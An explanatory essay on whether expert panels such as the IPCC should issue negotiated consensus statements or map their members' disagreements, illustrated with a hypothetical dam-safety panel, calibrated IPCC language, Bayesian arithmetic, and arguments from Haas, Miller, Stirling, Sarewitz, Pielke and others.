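# Should expert assessments seek consensus or map disagreement?

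## What an expert assessment can report

An expert assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge the state of knowledge on a question for decision-makers. Governments commission assessments on climate change, food safety, weapons programmes and artificial intelligence. The experts seldom agree on everything, so a panel must decide how to report their disagreements. It can aim for a consensus statement, which is wording that the members agree to issue as the panel's position even if some of them don't fully believe it. Or it can use disagreement-mapping, which means reporting the rival positions, who holds them and on what grounds, and what evidence would decide between them.

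Suppose a ministry asks nine engineers and geologists how likely an old earth dam is to fail within thirty years if nobody repairs it. Six put the chance between 1 and 3 per cent. Two put it near 20 per cent, because more water seeps out at the foot of the dam every year and they believe it is washing away the clay core. The six have seen the same readings and think the extra water is rain draining off the hillside. The ninth member distrusts the gauges and won't give a number.

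The panel could issue this consensus statement:

> The dam is unlikely to fail within thirty years. Its spillway and outer slopes are in good condition. Seepage has increased for uncertain reasons, and closer monitoring would reduce the uncertainty.

It could also issue a map of the disagreement:

> All nine members find the spillway and outer slopes in good condition. Six put the chance of failure within thirty years at 1 to 3 per cent and two at about 20 per cent. They differ over whether the extra seepage comes from the reservoir, through the core, or from rain on the hillside. Releasing dye into the reservoir would settle this within one wet season. One member considers the gauges too unreliable to support any figure.

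All nine experts can honestly sign the consensus statement, and it gives the minister one answer to act on. A map of their disagreement shows the minister what they dispute, but the minister must then decide how much weight to give a view held by two of the nine.

### Assessments, reviews, surveys and advice

The word "assessment" covers many kinds of work. Târziu (2024), in *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?*, cites a count of more than 140 environmental assessments since the late 1970s, most of which are only loosely alike. Some authors use only research that others have published, while others add their own new research. The best-known panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), uses only published work. Its chair, Jim Skea (2025), told a meeting in Athens that it assesses research but does not conduct it.

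A literature reviewer may stop once readers know what each study found, but assessment authors must also judge how far the studies, taken together, support an answer. A survey collects the opinions of many researchers who answer alone, without having to defend their answers to colleagues who disagree. Policy advice ends in a recommendation, whereas the principles that govern the work of the IPCC (2013) require its reports to be neutral with respect to policy. For the dam, the panel's job is to judge the chance of failure. A reviewer would instead summarise the research on seepage, a pollster would put the ministry's question to three hundred dam engineers, and an adviser would tell the minister whether to empty the reservoir.

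### Four things called consensus

People use the word "consensus" for four different things, and a panel can have one of them without the rest.

An expert assessment can report that the evidence converges. For a leaking dam, this would mean that the borehole samples, the chemistry of the seeping water and the history of similar dams all fit the same explanation. Counting the experts who agree cannot establish this. The philosopher Boaz Miller argues that agreement among experts is a mark of knowledge under three conditions: the evidence converges, the experts share standards of evidence, and they have diverse social profiles (summarised in De Pryck and Hulme, 2022, *Scientific Consensus-seeking*).

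A research community agrees on a claim when most specialists in the field accept it. Researchers can measure this agreement with a survey, as Bart Verheggen and colleagues did for climate science. A community may agree even when its evidence is thin, for instance because its members all trained in the same few departments.

Unanimity within a panel means that every member believes the claim, though philosophers have found it hard to define precisely. Margaret Gilbert distinguishes what a group believes as a group from what its members each believe, so a panel may hold a position that some members privately doubt. Steve Fuller asks how the agreement arose, since members may have reached a shared view through discussion or each held it before they met.

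Negotiated wording requires the least of panel members, who only have to refrain from objecting. The dam panel's consensus statement is an example. Its word "unlikely" covers eight estimates ranging from 1 to 20 per cent and one refusal to estimate.

An assessment can easily present one of these as another. In the foreword to the IPCC's first scientific report, in 1990, its co-chair John Houghton acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate". He cited a high degree of consensus among authors and reviewers, and concluded that the report was an authoritative statement of the views of the international scientific community. De Pryck and Hulme read the passage as basing the report's authority on consensus. But Houghton was drawing a conclusion about a whole research community from agreement among the people who wrote and checked the report.

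### What a full map contains

A full map of disagreement has five parts:

- The positions, in terms that the people who hold them would accept. "About 20 per cent" is a position. "Some members were more concerned" is not.
- The holders: how many members take each view, and who they are. If both pessimists at the dam were geologists and all six optimists were engineers, the minister would want to know.
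- The grounds on which each side relies, including its reading of the evidence that both sides share.
- The cruxes. A crux is a question on which two sides differ and whose answer would change the conclusion of at least one of them. The source of the water is a crux if the six would raise their estimate on learning that it comes through the core.
- The deciding evidence: an observation that would answer the crux, with some idea of how long it would take to get. Sometimes nothing useful can arrive before the decision, and sometimes the sides differ over values, which no measurement will settle. An honest map records that too.

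Panels often publish only some of these parts. A bare range of estimates, for example, gives the positions without the holders or the grounds.

### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC is the natural example, because its rules are public and detailed and reformers in other fields keep proposing to copy it. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988. Its members are governments, and volunteer scientists write its reports in three working groups, on the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways of limiting climate change. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, call consensus the hallmark of the process. The steps below follow the IPCC's procedures, last amended in Batumi, Georgia (IPCC 2013), with examples from the Seventh Assessment, now in preparation.

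Work begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The governments then decide whether to commission the report. If they do, they agree its outline, schedule and budget. The IPCC agreed the three outlines for the Seventh Assessment in February 2025.

Governments and observer organisations next propose authors. The bureau of each working group, a committee elected by the member governments, chooses among them and may add other experts. It must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, normally with at least two authors from developing countries, as well as gender balance and a mix of newcomers and veterans. Whether an IPCC report includes dissenting views can therefore depend on who is selected to write it. The selection for the current cycle took place in August 2025, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

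Each chapter's lead authors then write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed literature. They must identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, along with the relevant arguments. This comes close to requiring them to map disagreement, although they judge which views have enough support to qualify.

Two rounds of review follow. Outside experts comment on the first draft. Davies (2026), in *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*, reports more than 4,000 comments on a single chapter of the current physical-science report. Governments and experts both review the second draft, and each government submits one combined set of comments. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who write none of it. They check that the authors have considered each substantive comment and that the text adequately reflects genuine controversies (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025).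 After the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

In the last step, for which the IPCC is famous, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until they agree on each sentence. The chapter authors advise on whether the wording still fits the chapters. The IPCC calls this "approval". The chapters, which are far longer, receive only "acceptance", which means that delegates agree a chapter is comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating its sentences. If the approved summary is inconsistent with a chapter, the authors amend the chapter and list the changes.

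An IPCC assessment contains two kinds of agreement. A team of scientists reaches a judgement in each chapter, and then governments and scientists negotiate a summary that no delegation blocks. The IPCC's principles commit all of them to "best endeavours to reach consensus". If they cannot reach consensus on a report, delegates must explain their differing views and, if a member asks, have them recorded. In effect, the rules allow a minority statement, which is a dissent by named members printed with the report, but De Pryck and Hulme note that delegations rarely use this option.

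Governments now dispute what this rule means. In submissions that the IPCC (2026) collated in March, India held that without consensus there can be no approval and no report. Saudi Arabia opposed any route around consensus. The United Kingdom wanted formal voting on procedural questions, which the existing principles seem to permit when consensus fails. The dispute matters in practice because by October 2026 governments had failed at six meetings in a row to agree when to publish the current reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) records that a further session in December put the question off again.

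### How the authors word a finding

IPCC authors report their main findings in calibrated language, using terms such as "likely" or "high confidence" to stand for a stated probability or grade of evidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules, and the IPCC kept the framework for its Sixth Assessment.

An author team starts by grading a finding on two scales. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. It rates the agreement as low, medium or high. This gives nine combinations, from "limited evidence, low agreement" to "robust evidence, high agreement".

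The team uses the grid to choose a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, and two teams may assign different levels to the same combination. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two grades without a confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues insist that confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean an 80 per cent chance of being right.

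Probabilities have their own vocabulary, which authors use when statistics, model runs or the judgements of experts allow them to put numbers on an outcome:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

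The ranges have fuzzy boundaries and overlap on purpose, so an outcome with a 95 per cent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. They should give a likelihood for an event only when they have high or very high confidence in the finding, and they then need not state that confidence separately.

### What a reader can learn about dissent

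Suppose a chapter contained this finding: "Wetter winters have increased seepage through old earth dams (medium evidence, low agreement)." Readers would learn from the label that experts disagree and that there is a moderate amount of evidence. They wouldn't learn how many camps there are, who is in them, what each relies on, or what would settle the dispute, all of which a map of the disagreement would include.

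A confidence level carries less information about dissent because it merges the grades for evidence and agreement. "Medium confidence" can come from a large body of good studies that conflict, or from a smaller body that all point the same way. When a report uses a likelihood term, it usually leaves out the agreement grade. On the IPCC's scale, the dam panel's "unlikely" covers estimates of both 1 per cent and 20 per cent. "Very unlikely" would have covered the estimates of six members but not those of two others.

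The IPCC's procedures tie calibrated language to the level of agreement in the literature, which can differ from the level of agreement within the author team. If the team splits nine to three over how to read that literature, the agreement rating need not show the split.

The missing detail belongs in the chapter text, where authors should give what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, a description of how they weighed the evidence and the agreement behind each key finding. A good account may include the rival positions and the reasons for them, at least for people who read past the summary. Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise teams to decide early where they will describe a "range of views" and where they need a "collective view", so a single assessment can do both. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. To counter this, they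 suggest that each author privately write down an estimate of the uncertainty before the discussion starts, but they don't ask teams to publish those estimates.

De Pryck and Hulme quote two opposite descriptions of the IPCC's statements, both from work by the historian Paul Edwards, thirteen years apart. In one, the statements are the lowest common denominator of what the vast majority of scientists accept. In the other, they bring controversy inside the consensus and capture the full range of expert opinion. Chapter teams for the Sixth Assessment were asked to seek the "full range of views", but the guidance did not explain exactly what that meant or how to do it.

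## The case for one agreed statement

People who want a panel to issue one agreed statement argue that governments negotiate more easily when they share a set of facts, that agreement among experts is evidence that they are right, and that outsiders can't judge between experts and so need the panel to do it for them. But these arguments support different sorts of agreement, and wording that works well in a negotiation may be weak evidence that the experts are right.

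### Common facts for governments

In his foreword to the IPCC's first scientific report, *Climate Change* (1990), John Houghton promised governments a "firm scientific foundation" for the climate negotiations they were preparing. He wrote that 170 scientists from 25 countries had contributed to the report and another 200 had reviewed it. The summary, he wrote, was for readers with little scientific background who needed a clear statement of what researchers knew and how uncertain it was. The abstract of the IPCC's *Climate Change 1994* described the panel's purpose as providing an "authoritative international consensus of scientific opinion".

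The political scientist Peter Haas has a theory of why such a consensus might influence governments. In his *Introduction* to a journal issue on expertise and diplomacy, Haas (1992) describes "epistemic communities", which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise on a policy problem. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

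Such a network gains influence when governments are uncertain. After a crisis, for example, ministers may not understand a problem well enough to know where their country's interests lie. They turn to experts, who explain the causes and the likely results of each response, and then work out what they stand to gain or lose. The experts' colleagues abroad give other governments the same explanation, so the governments' views of their interests move closer together. Members of the network also take posts in ministries and international secretariats, which keeps their ideas in circulation after the crisis. One of Haas's examples is the protection of the ozone layer, where atmospheric scientists employed by industry held to their scientific beliefs even though these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs.

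He argues that states must reach some consensus about a problem's nature and scope before they can decide whether to tackle it together. He also argues that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politicians tend to settle the issue more on its political merits than on its technical ones. On this view, a panel that publishes its disagreements makes it more likely that politics will decide a technical question. Advocates of a consensus panel for AI can make the same argument.

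One statement also leaves less room for selective quotation. If the dam panel publishes its map of the disagreement, the town downstream will quote the 20 per cent, the finance ministry will quote the six members who said 1 to 3 per cent, and anyone who wants to delay will quote the member who distrusts the gauges. With the consensus statement, they all have to start from the same words. The IPCC's line-by-line approval helps too, because a government that later disputes a sentence is disputing something its own delegates accepted. Politicians have used the IPCC's consensus in this way. A month before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, Kevin Rudd, then Australia's prime minister, attributed the IPCC's conclusion to 4,000 scientists and called it intellectually dishonest to present their consensus as "little more than an unfolding debate" (quoted in De Pryck and Hulme).

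But agreement on the facts often fails to produce agreement on policy, as Haas acknowledges. American and British regulators responded differently to the same evidence on whether the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin cause cancer. In talks on international commodity agreements, experts agreed that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate collapsed. It is also hard to say how often Haas's mechanism works. Cross points out in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) that most later research looked only at groups of scientists, through single case studies. A single case can show that experts agreed before governments signed a treaty, but not how often experts agreed and governments did nothing.

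Applying the theory to an appointed panel raises another difficulty, because the members of Haas's networks already share their beliefs when a government consults them. A panel that has to bargain over its text may have no such shared view, and the text may be vague enough for each side to quote the part it likes. From the dam panel's statement, the finance ministry can quote "unlikely to fail" and the town can quote "seepage has increased for uncertain reasons."

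A panel that rests its authority on agreement is also easy for its opponents to attack. De Pryck and Hulme observe that many critics of the IPCC share its defenders' belief that properly done science ends in unanimity. For those critics, a single credible dissenter discredits the whole report.

The political argument would work just as well if the experts agreed on something false. Haas, who is studying how experts influence policy, accepts that the knowledge they agree on need not be true. Defenders of a consensus need a separate argument to show that it is likely to be correct.

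### Agreement as evidence

Suppose the minister asks five experts whether the extra seepage comes through the core of the dam. Each works alone and is right 60 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. All five answer yes.

If the water does come through the core, the chance of getting five yeses is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8 per cent. If it doesn't, all five must be wrong, and the chance of that is 0.4⁵, or about 1.0 per cent. The first figure is 7.6 times the second:

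(0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁵ = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

By Bayes' rule, the minister should multiply the odds of a leaking core by 7.6. If she started at even odds, she should now be 88 per cent confident, although each expert alone is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

Now suppose that only the first expert studies the readings and the other four repeat her answer. The minister still hears five yeses, but she would hear all five whenever the first expert said yes, so they are no more evidence than one yes. They raise the odds by a factor of 1.5, which takes the minister's probability from 50 to 60 per cent.

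Negotiated wording causes a different problem. Suppose the five do form their views independently, but have promised to issue the majority view as their joint position. They will then issue a joint answer whether they split five to nil or three to two. A majority of the five is right 68 per cent of the time, so their joint yes multiplies the odds by 0.68 ÷ 0.32, or about 2.2.

| What the minister learns | Odds multiply by | Her confidence, starting from 50% |
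|---|---|---|
| All five independent experts say yes | 7.6 | 88% |
| Four of the five say yes, one says no | 3.4 | 77% |
| Three say yes, two say no | 1.5 | 60% |
| The panel says yes and always adopts its majority view | 2.2 | 68% |
| One expert says yes and four copy her | 1.5 | 60% |

Unanimity is strong evidence only if the members would have refused to sign when they disagreed. A published vote of four to one is therefore stronger evidence than a joint statement from a panel that was always going to issue one. Participants in the IPCC commit in advance to using their "best endeavours" to reach consensus, and the harder they try, the less their success reveals about what each of them thinks.

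Defenders of panels can answer that discussion makes experts more accurate. Boaz Miller takes up this point in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller, 2013), starting from Alvin Goldman's example of a group that blindly follows a guru. The followers' agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word, and Goldman concludes that a second expert's agreement matters only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. An expert who hears a colleague's view and examines it critically can still meet that test. But Miller thinks the demand for independence overlooks that critical discussion can lead a group to a better-supported conclusion than its members would have reached alone, and that a large group can divide up the work.

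If discussion turns five separate judgements into one that is right 80 per cent of the time, the panel's answer multiplies the odds that its conclusion is true by 4. To match five independent experts who all agree, the panel would have to be right 88 per cent of the time. Discussion could make it that accurate if each member holds part of the evidence, but this is less likely if all of them have read the same papers and the most senior member talks first.

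### When agreement reflects knowledge

Miller proposes that outsiders should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. They first have to rule out other explanations, including luck, a shared bias, evidence that misleads all the experts, and other reasons for agreeing, such as protecting their profession's standing. His three conditions (shared standards, converging evidence and social diversity) serve to rule these out, and a group can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

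Without shared standards and concepts, experts may not be agreeing to the same thing. They don't have to interpret a theory identically, though. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics. By contrast, drafters at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo left terms such as "reproductive rights" and "family planning" open to several readings in the final document, which let people with very different views act as if they agreed. The dam panel's "unlikely" has the same problem because it can also be read in several ways.

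Miller counts evidence as convergent only if the group isn't ignoring or suppressing contrary findings, because a large and varied group can still be wrong together. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An eminent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory, that bacteria were to blame. Physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory that would replace years of antacids with one course of antibiotics. These influences had little to do with one another, but they all favoured the same mistake. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics to make his case, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work. In the arithmetic above, then, five experts who have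 never met may still not be independent, because they can all have learned the same error from the same paper.

The last condition is social diversity. Suppose every kind of study found passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies had helped pay for all of them. The funding would then explain their agreement better than the truth would. Miller would want the consensus to include researchers without ties to the industry, and non-smokers as well as smokers. Diversity also helps against biases that nobody has thought of.

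De Pryck and Hulme doubt that the IPCC can easily meet these conditions. Its authors come from disciplines with different standards of evidence, and choosing them partly by nationality can conflict with choosing them for expertise. Miller's test is also hard to apply to a bare consensus statement, because readers need to know who agreed, what they meant and which evidence they relied on, and the statement includes none of this. A map of disagreement includes much of it.

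In *Why Trust Science?*, the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that there is no single scientific method, and that scientific claims earn trust through the social process by which researchers vet them. Consensus then serves as a sign that a matter is settled. Simply counting the experts who agree misses the value of this vetting. If many capable people have tried and failed to find fault with a claim, it is more likely to be true, even if they all read each other's work.

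Her best-known evidence comes from a research literature, not a panel. In 2004 she led an analysis of 928 papers on "global climate change" published between 1993 and 2003, and found none that disagreed with the view that humans are causing warming (*Why Do We Ignore the Dire Warnings of Scientists?*, The Saturday Evening Post, 2019). These researchers had no common text to negotiate, so their agreement is closer to that of the five separate experts. It isn't the same, because climate researchers share data and models, and a paper that doesn't dispute a claim may simply be about something else.

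An IPCC chapter gets some of this vetting from its reviewers. The delegates who approve the summary line by line also consider whether their governments can accept each sentence. A sentence that passes both review and approval is probably well supported. But a reader can't infer much from a claim's absence from the summary, since the delegates may have dropped it because it was false, trivial or unacceptable to one government.

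### Readers who cannot judge for themselves

A panel that only lists its members' views leaves the hardest judgement to someone less able to make it than they are. The minister with the map of disagreement about the dam isn't an engineer. If she follows the majority, she will put the chance of failure at about 2 per cent. If she averages the eight estimates, she will get about 6.5 per cent, and if she prefers to be cautious, she will use 20 per cent. If the repairs are worth their cost only when the risk is above 5 per cent, whether the dam is repaired depends on which of these rules she picks, and nothing in her training helps her to pick one. The panel members can at least argue over whether rain on the hillside could account for that much water.

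The philosopher Stephen John (2018) goes further. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he uses the case of climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent with the public. He reasons that non-experts mostly learn from institutions whose workings they never see, and that they gain true beliefs if those institutions reliably put out well-founded claims. Showing them the workings may not help. John compares it with publicising what goes on inside a sausage factory, which doesn't necessarily sell more sausages. People who think scientists simply observe the facts may see an ordinary argument between researchers and wrongly conclude that the finding is unsound.

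John criticises openness in general, and his reasoning favours a consensus statement over a map of disagreement wherever the map would mislead its readers. It doesn't favour secrecy everywhere, because even if openness is not a basic duty, scientists may still owe it to people who would learn from it. A minister with technical staff is better placed to learn from a map than someone who sees one line of it in a headline.

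Critics reply that experts are poor judges of what other people can cope with. Moore (2018) answers John with a 1961 survey of American doctors, in which about 90 per cent said they would choose not to tell a patient of a cancer diagnosis. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, calls John's position epistemic paternalism and rejects it. *Lying increases trust in science* accepts part of John's premise, that openness about bad news lowers trust, but proposes correcting the public's idealised picture of science instead of protecting it. Researchers have run experiments to test how the public reacts.

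Experts may also have their own reasons for hiding a dispute. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a consensus report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements among them about safe doses. They believed the public handled scientific uncertainty badly, but Miller recounts that they also worried physicists would claim the subject if the geneticists looked divided.

The minister is also not quite as helpless as the argument from lay dependence suggests. She can ask which members have judged other dams correctly, who would profit from the repairs, and whether the six have an answer to what the two say about the core, and she can pay for the dye test. But she can do these things only if someone tells her what the members disagree about, and the consensus statement gives her only "closer monitoring".

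She needs the panel to help her weigh the two views, and the word "unlikely" doesn't help her do that. If the panel members had worked through the evidence together and told her that, as a group, they put the risk at about 6 per cent, they would have made the hard judgement for her. They could still have printed the two rival estimates underneath.

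## The case for setting out competing positions

The dam's chance of failure is about 20 per cent if reservoir water is coming through the core, and about 2 per cent if the extra water is rain. A group estimate of 6 per cent would describe neither of the situations the panel members have in mind. In *Keep it complex*, Andy Stirling (2010) argues that experts should give decision-makers both statements instead of blending them. He calls such advice plural, because it sets out each reasonable reading of the evidence, and conditional, because it ties each reading to the assumptions and values behind it.

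Other writers reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Daniel Sarewitz thinks consensus reports record negotiated compromises, Jeroen van der Sluijs and Mike Hulme worry about how such reports affect politics, and Roger Pielke wants advisers to widen the range of policy options. Philosophers of science add arguments about how researchers should divide their work and how much evidence is enough.

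### Advice that begins with "if"

Stirling, who works on science policy at the University of Sussex, asks whether experts know what could happen and whether they know how likely it is. The answers give him four situations:

- Risk: experts can list the outcomes and put dependable probabilities on them, as they can for road accidents.
- Uncertainty: they can list the outcomes but can't give dependable probabilities. The dam panel's ninth member thinks the panel is in this position.
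- Ambiguity: they disagree about which outcomes or options matter, or about the question itself. "Is the dam safe?" and "Is it safer than an empty reservoir in a drought?" may have different answers.
- Ignorance: they don't know what they have failed to consider. Chlorine compounds that seemed inert and harmless turned out to damage the ozone layer.

Stirling thinks a single figure suits only the first of these, but committees often produce one in all four. He has sat on panels that set standards for toxic substances and recalls members spending hours negotiating one interpretation when they could have written down why they differed. He cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, as a better model because it reports individual members' differing recommendations and their reasons.

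### How the ranking of power stations changes

Stirling's main example is research on the external costs of electricity, meaning the damage to health and the environment that producers don't pay for. Of the 63 studies he counts, many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. He argues that the studies together could support almost any ranking of electricity technologies.

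Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up Scientific Incertitude*, credits the data to the economist Thomas Sundqvist. Sundqvist and Soderholm (2003), in *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation*, give these figures, in US cents per kilowatt-hour at 1998 prices:

| Source of electricity | Number of estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 36 | 0.004 | 6.38 | 67.72 |
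| Oil | 20 | 0.03 | 9.11 | 39.93 |
| Gas | 31 | 0.003 | 2.62 | 13.22 |
| Nuclear | 21 | 0.0003 | 0.81 | 64.45 |
| Hydro | 16 | 0 | 0.32 | 26.26 |
| Wind | 18 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Solar | 11 | 0 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Biomass | 22 | 0 | 2.68 | 22.09 |

The highest estimate for nuclear power is more than 200,000 times the lowest. The cheapest new power stations at the time generated electricity for 2.5 to 7 cents, so the damage from coal could be trivial or many times the cost of the electricity.

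Two German studies show how the ranking of energy sources can change. In 1988 Hohmeyer put the external cost of nuclear power at 7.2 to 14.9 cents and that of fossil fuels at 2.4 to 6.5 cents. A few years later Friedrich and his colleagues put nuclear at 0.03 to 0.56 cents and coal at 0.36 to 0.86 cents. A minister who read only Hohmeyer would think nuclear power did more damage than fossil fuels, while one who read only Friedrich would probably think it did less than coal. Rankings of other technologies also differ between studies. A Swedish study put hydropower at 7.8 to 18.5 cents and coal at 0.8 to 16.9, and a Dutch one found that biomass did about twice as much damage as coal.

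The two German teams used different methods. Hohmeyer worked from the top down, dividing an estimate of damage across a whole country among the sources of pollution. This method doesn't distinguish a power station beside a city from one on an empty coast. Friedrich's team worked from the bottom up, tracing emissions from particular power stations to the people and crops they harm. Critics say this method tends to leave out damage for which nobody has good data. Conditional advice would have given the German minister both results and the weakness of each method.

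More research hasn't narrowed the spread. Sovacool, Kim and Yang (2021), in *The hidden costs of energy and mobility*, reviewed 83 studies of electricity and found estimates of the damage from coal ranging from 0.02 to 158 cents, at 2018 prices. The results also depend on the choice of average. Nuclear power does more damage than gas by the mean (5.6 against 3.5 cents) but far less by the median (0.4 against 2.9 cents). The worldwide total is $11.6 trillion a year using the mean and $3.8 trillion using the median.

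Some of the spread is legitimate, because an old coal plant in a crowded region does more harm than a modern one elsewhere. But experts can also differ when they have the same data. De Pryck and Hulme cite an experiment by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, who gave 29 teams of analysts the same football records and asked whether referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't.

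Still, Stirling goes too far in saying that the energy studies could support almost any ranking. Sundqvist and Soderholm tentatively conclude that coal and oil do the most damage and that wind, solar and hydropower tend to do the least. They report that this pattern held after they allowed for differences in method, national income and how much of the fuel cycle a study covered. Among the studies they tabulate that priced both wind and coal (or fossil fuels as a group), all but one put wind's range below the fossil fuel range. The exception, from 1982, has overlapping ranges. A good map of this field would start with the finding that wind does less damage than coal, and then set out the dispute over nuclear power.

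### Bargains and values

In *The voice of science: let's agree to disagree*, Daniel Sarewitz (2011) objects to the way expert panels reach agreement. He had just spent more than a year on a panel of 18 experts writing about geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counter warming. Some members thought the word too imprecise or too controversial, while others thought replacing it would cause confusion. The report's title used both "geoengineering" and "climate remediation". Sarewitz didn't mind the original word, but he gave way on it and several other points so that colleagues would support him on matters he cared about more.

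Sarewitz says many ideas dropped out because too few members backed them, not because anyone had shown them to be wrong. New and controversial proposals are the hardest to agree on, so panels tend to produce bland recommendations and calls for more research. Readers who take the final text for a scientific finding can't tell which sentences the evidence supports and which came from bargaining. He would prefer panels to publish their disagreements as the US Supreme Court does, with signed opinions and dissents argued as forcefully as the majority's view.

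He also argues that a panel can't end a political dispute by answering a technical question. In 2009 an American task force concluded that doctors were overusing mammograms. Opponents of the health-care reform then before Congress seized on the finding as a threat to patients' freedom to choose. More evidence about tumours couldn't have settled who should make that choice. Sarewitz (2004) had earlier examined the dispute over Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of environmentalists' claims. Lomborg's opponents said he misunderstood the data, but some scientists supported him. Sarewitz asked whether the science was incomplete enough to allow both readings. In a complicated field, each side can keep finding technical grounds to dispute the other's claims, so more research may prolong an argument that is really about values.

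The account of the geoengineering panel is good evidence that bargaining happens, though it comes from one member and covers one panel. The mammogram case is weaker support for publishing disagreement. It shows that a consensus report did not calm a political fight, but Sarewitz gives no example of a published disagreement that did better. The Supreme Court's split decisions have often left the public dispute as heated as before.

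### What consensus does to politics

*Beyond consensus* (van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen, 2010) describes three ways for advisers to handle uncertainty: quantify it, build a consensus, or be open about what nobody knows. Numbers can create an illusion of certainty, consensus tends to give too little attention to dissent, and openness tends to give too little attention to what scientists agree on. Governments chose consensus when they set up the IPCC. According to the paper, the IPCC's chapters do report diverging views, but its summaries don't show where the disagreements lie, so a politician would have to read the whole assessment to find them.

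The main example is the Dutch parliament. Over twenty years, members from across the political spectrum asked about uncertainties in climate science. Governments kept replying that the uncertainties were real but that policy rested on the IPCC's reports and the precautionary principle. This long helped maintain broad political agreement on climate policy, but it also made attacking the science the best strategy for anyone who wanted to change the policy. Members may really have objected to the cost, or to the role the policy gave the state, but the debate was about temperature records. By 2010, mistakes in the IPCC's 2007 report, including one about Himalayan glaciers, were front-page news.

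This account of how an argument about policy becomes an argument about science is plausible. But the Dutch government had made its policy depend on a scientific report, and critics might have attacked the report for that reason, however it presented disagreement. Van der Sluijs and colleagues don't compare the Netherlands with a country whose advisers published a map of the disagreement, so they can't separate the two explanations.

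Hulme, a geographer, is more concerned with the authority of science. De Pryck and Hulme collect arguments against consensus, including that officially recognising minority views would show outsiders that a panel had treated its critics fairly, and that people accept the decisions of courts and parliaments even though these are made by majority. Hulme also cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who said he would tend to trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it.

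The arithmetic of the five experts supports Elster's remark, but the comparison with courts is less convincing. People obey a court because the law gives it the power to end a case, whether or not its majority is right. A scientific panel has no such power, and its report is useful only if it is likely to be correct.

### A wider choice of actions

In *Sarewitz on Consensus* (2011), Pielke, a political scientist, repeated Sarewitz's warning that a consensus may leave out some of the most important parts of science. His own proposal, in *The Honest Broker* (2007), is that advisers set out several ways for a government to reach a goal, or say which action suits which goal, and leave elected politicians to choose. For the dam, an honest broker might list repairing the core, keeping the water level low, installing sirens in the valley and buying out the houses below. A panel that reports only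 the chance of failure mentions none of these options. Pielke's examples include the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave the US Congress reports with options for action until Congress closed it in the 1990s.

He doesn't think every question calls for setting out competing positions. When people share a goal and the facts are clear, one answer serves them well. People in the path of a tornado, for example, all want to survive, and they mainly need to know where it is heading. But people who disagree about abortion want different things, and no scientific finding would reconcile them.

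Experts can be honest brokers, in Pielke's sense, even when they agree on the facts. For example, nine engineers who all put a risk at 2 per cent could still offer a minister four courses of action. Pielke's argument therefore supports including more options in a report, and is compatible with a consensus statement about the facts.

### Dissent as a way to divide the work

The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues in *Social Empiricism* (2001) that a research field can be healthy without moving towards consensus. When rival theories each explain some results that the others can't, she thinks researchers should spread their effort across them, roughly in proportion to those successes. She considers consensus appropriate only when one theory accounts for all the successes. Individual researchers may favour a theory because of where they trained or out of ambition, and the field can still do well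 if such influences don't all favour the same theory.

The peptic ulcer case shows what a field can gain. Imagine ten laboratories at a time when researchers give the acid theory a 70 per cent chance of being right and the bacterial theory 30 per cent. Each laboratory has a 30 per cent chance of finding a cure if it is working on the right theory, and none otherwise. If all ten work on acid, the chance that at least one of them finds a cure is

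0.7 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 68 per cent.

If six work on acid and four on bacteria, it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 85 per cent.

A field does better when some laboratories work on the theory everyone considers less likely. Philip Kitcher made a similar argument in 1990 about how scientists should divide their labour.

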